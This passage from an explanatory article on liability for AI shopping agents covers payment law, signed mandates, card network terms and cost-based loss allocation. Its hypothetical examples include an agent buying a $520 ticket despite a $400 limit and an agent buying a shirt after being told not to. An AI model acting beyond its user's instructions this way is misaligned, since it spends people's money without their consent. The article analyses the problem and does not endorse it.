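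A British user who set the same limit would have a stronger argument than an American with a debit card. She could argue that she consented only to payments of up to $400, so the bank should refund this one. The bank could reply that she had consented in the agreed way when she enrolled her card with the agent. The Treasury asked in July 2026 whether the rules on consent and liability should change for agents, but it had not published its response by mid-November.

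The UK regulations originally implemented the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which also makes authorization depend on the payer's consent. In November 2026, the European Commission proposed more specific rules for shopping agents as part of its Digital Fairness Act. Users would choose whether an agent must ask them to confirm every contract, some contracts, or none. They could also set a price above which it has to ask, and change the setting at any time.

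With a $400 threshold, the agent would have had to ask before it bought the $520 ticket. If the agent's provider earned a commission on the sale, the agent would have had to disclose the commission and get the user's confirmation, even if she had turned confirmations off. But the proposal is not yet law, and it leaves the validity of contracts to national courts. A provider that broke the rules could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but the fine alone would not return the user's $520.

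### What a signed record can prove

All of these rules are hard to apply if nobody can establish what the user authorized. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

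One cause is that the user may have given the agent standing access weeks earlier. Many services issue an access token, which an application uses instead of a password. If that token permits checkout, the retailer will accept the order even if the user only asked the agent to search this time. Fowler's logins likewise let Operator pay for the eggs.

Luitel describes a chain of evidence that would connect the records. For the flight, it would work as follows:

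1. The agent's provider keeps the user's original request and converts it into limits that other companies' systems can check, such as one ticket for less than $400.
2. The user sees these limits and approves them before the agent starts.
3. The provider digitally signs a record that ties together her account, the agent and the task. The airline and the payment service can then check who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it.
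4. A system compares each action with the limits before the agent takes it, and blocks the $520 purchase.
5. The airline and the payment service link their own records to the same task, so an investigator can trace the charge back to the request.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the user authorized in digitally signed "mandates" for the checkout and the payment. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, in April 2026. The protocol is still in development, and a newer version supports purchases made while the user is away.

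If a user's mandate limits a purchase to under $400 and the receipt shows $520, the record proves that the agent exceeded its authority, and nobody has to work out what she wanted. That proof may not get her money back, because Regulation E's comment makes a consumer liable when a person she trusted exceeds the authority given. The record would help her more in Britain, or in a claim against the provider.

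A signed record is much less useful when the agent makes a bad choice within the limits. Suppose the agent instead finds a ticket for $390, with one hour to change planes. In a similar example from Goodwin, the passenger also has to clear customs and recheck her bags in that hour. The ticket satisfies every limit the user set, but she may well miss her second flight. She could argue that she obviously wanted a journey she could complete. The mandate would show only that she had approved a ticket costing less than $400.

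Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that a signature can't prove that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in her interest or was free of outside incentives. Wagman wants mandates to include priorities, acceptable trade-offs and conditions for when the agent should ask the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would have stopped the $520 purchase even without a price limit, though no list of conditions will cover every journey.

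The limits may also contain a wrong guess. If the provider's system had turned the request into "non-stop preferred, maximum $550" and the user had approved it without reading closely, her signature would count against her. A court would need to see both her original words and the version she signed.

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also have a federal standards agency identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require the chain of evidence across different companies' systems that the shirt buyer lacks.

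### Proposals and company terms in late 2026

A New York enforcement attorney has argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Under that approach, the agent's provider would pay for the flight, not the user, her bank or the airline. The approach would be harder to apply to the $390 ticket, because the agent followed all its express instructions. New York's acting financial superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, has spoken more generally about keeping long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows (Pizzolato, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*, 2026).

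Banks have mostly asked for clearer rules without offering to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association acknowledges that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes and suggests private rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks. It considers immediate legislation unlikely and perhaps unnecessary. A representative of another trade group told a congressman that regulators and Congress should carefully consider what happens when an agent makes an unauthorized payment, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

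Visa has gone further with its rules of 24 October 2026, which make the cardholder responsible for an agent provider's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted by TinyFish. But according to Chargeflow, the same rules require the provider to use only criteria that the cardholder has defined, so an agent that spent $520 against a $400 limit would have broken them. Visa could remove the provider from its programme, but this would not refund the cardholder, and the rules create no special procedure for disputing an agent's purchase.

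In April 2026, American Express announced a protection for eligible US credit card customers when a registered agent's purchase departs from the customer's authenticated request. Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the agent must have sent that request to American Express, and the customer must first try to return the purchase where possible. The protection can cover the full price and other reasonable charges. The company originally described it as a future benefit, but by November Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* named American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases.

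Under these terms, the $520 flight would probably qualify. A request for the "best" flight might not, because the company may refuse claims where the request was subjective or impossible to verify. The protection is weakest where the agent has to infer the most. It also works poorly for a purchase the user never requested, because there would be no authenticated request to compare it with. An American Express executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that agents can buy only when cardmembers direct them to, so the company's main safeguard against such a purchase would be to refuse the payment.

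Consumer advocates have asked for stronger protection but have not settled on who should pay. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* lists liability for an AI's mistakes among the unresolved questions. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has asked the CFPB to update Regulation E so that consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to correct errors. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has opposed new laws on AI agents for now but has warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame.

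AI providers can avoid many of these disputes by asking for approval. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires users to approve each payment with a check such as a face scan. The user in the example would have seen the $520 price and could have refused it. According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve customers' existing rights to dispute card payments. Those rights don't clearly cover a poorly chosen purchase that the user authorized and received. OpenAI plans to add pre-approved purchases, which will make such cases more likely.

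### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

Wagman suggests assigning the loss to whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. In an invented example, an agent books a million flights a year and breaks a stated price limit on 1% of them, by an average of $120. The 10,000 mistakes cost $1.2 million. The provider could block payments above the limit for $100,000 a year, or 10 cents a booking. If users instead spent two minutes checking each booking, and their time was worth $15 an hour, it would cost them 50 cents a booking, or $500,000 a year.

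The provider can prevent these mistakes most cheaply, but if users bear the loss, it gains little from spending the $100,000 beyond keeping its customers happy. Making the provider bear the loss gives it a financial reason to spend that money, because it would avoid paying $1.2 million.

The answer changes when the mistake concerns something the user didn't mention. If she needs three hours between flights because she walks slowly, she can say so in a few seconds, while the provider would have to ask every customer about their health. But the provider is better placed to know that an hour is too short to clear customs and recheck bags. It could also state its assumption about non-stop flights before booking.

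Banks and merchants can prevent few of these errors today because they can't see the user's instructions. Signed mandates could change that by sending the payment service the $400 limit along with the payment request, so that it could automatically refuse the $520 charge. A sensible rule would then make the provider pay if it failed to pass on the limit, and the payment service pay if it ignored a limit it received.

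The card industry has used a similar rule to encourage the adoption of chip cards, making whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. Wagman considers private standards poorly suited to assigning liability because every company involved wants someone else to pay. The chip-card rule qualifies this view, since card networks can evidently impose losses on companies that depend on them. However, Visa's rule for agents assigns responsibility to cardholders, who have no say in writing it and cannot fix the software.

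The party that can prevent a loss may not be the one best able to absorb it. In the example, the provider could cover all $1.2 million by adding $1.20 to the price of each booking, whereas a single user might lose $520 at once. A large airline could absorb many such losses, but a small shop could not, and a new AI company might struggle to. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers* reports that insurers are still working out whether existing policies cover agents' purchases.

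Card issuers are well placed to refund the customer first, since they have money and already handle disputes. A refund would spare the customer a lawsuit over $120. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue such small claims, partly because arbitration clauses often prevent them from suing as a group. But if issuers also bore the final loss, the provider would have little reason to improve its agent. The issuer should therefore be able to recover the refund from the provider when the agent broke a recorded limit.

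A refund for the $390 ticket would be harder to automate. The issuer would have to decide whether a competent agent should have booked a one-hour connection, and the airline's published minimum connection times would be better evidence of that than whether the customer regrets the booking. A card company that excludes subjective requests is unlikely to volunteer to pay for refunds that depend on such judgements.
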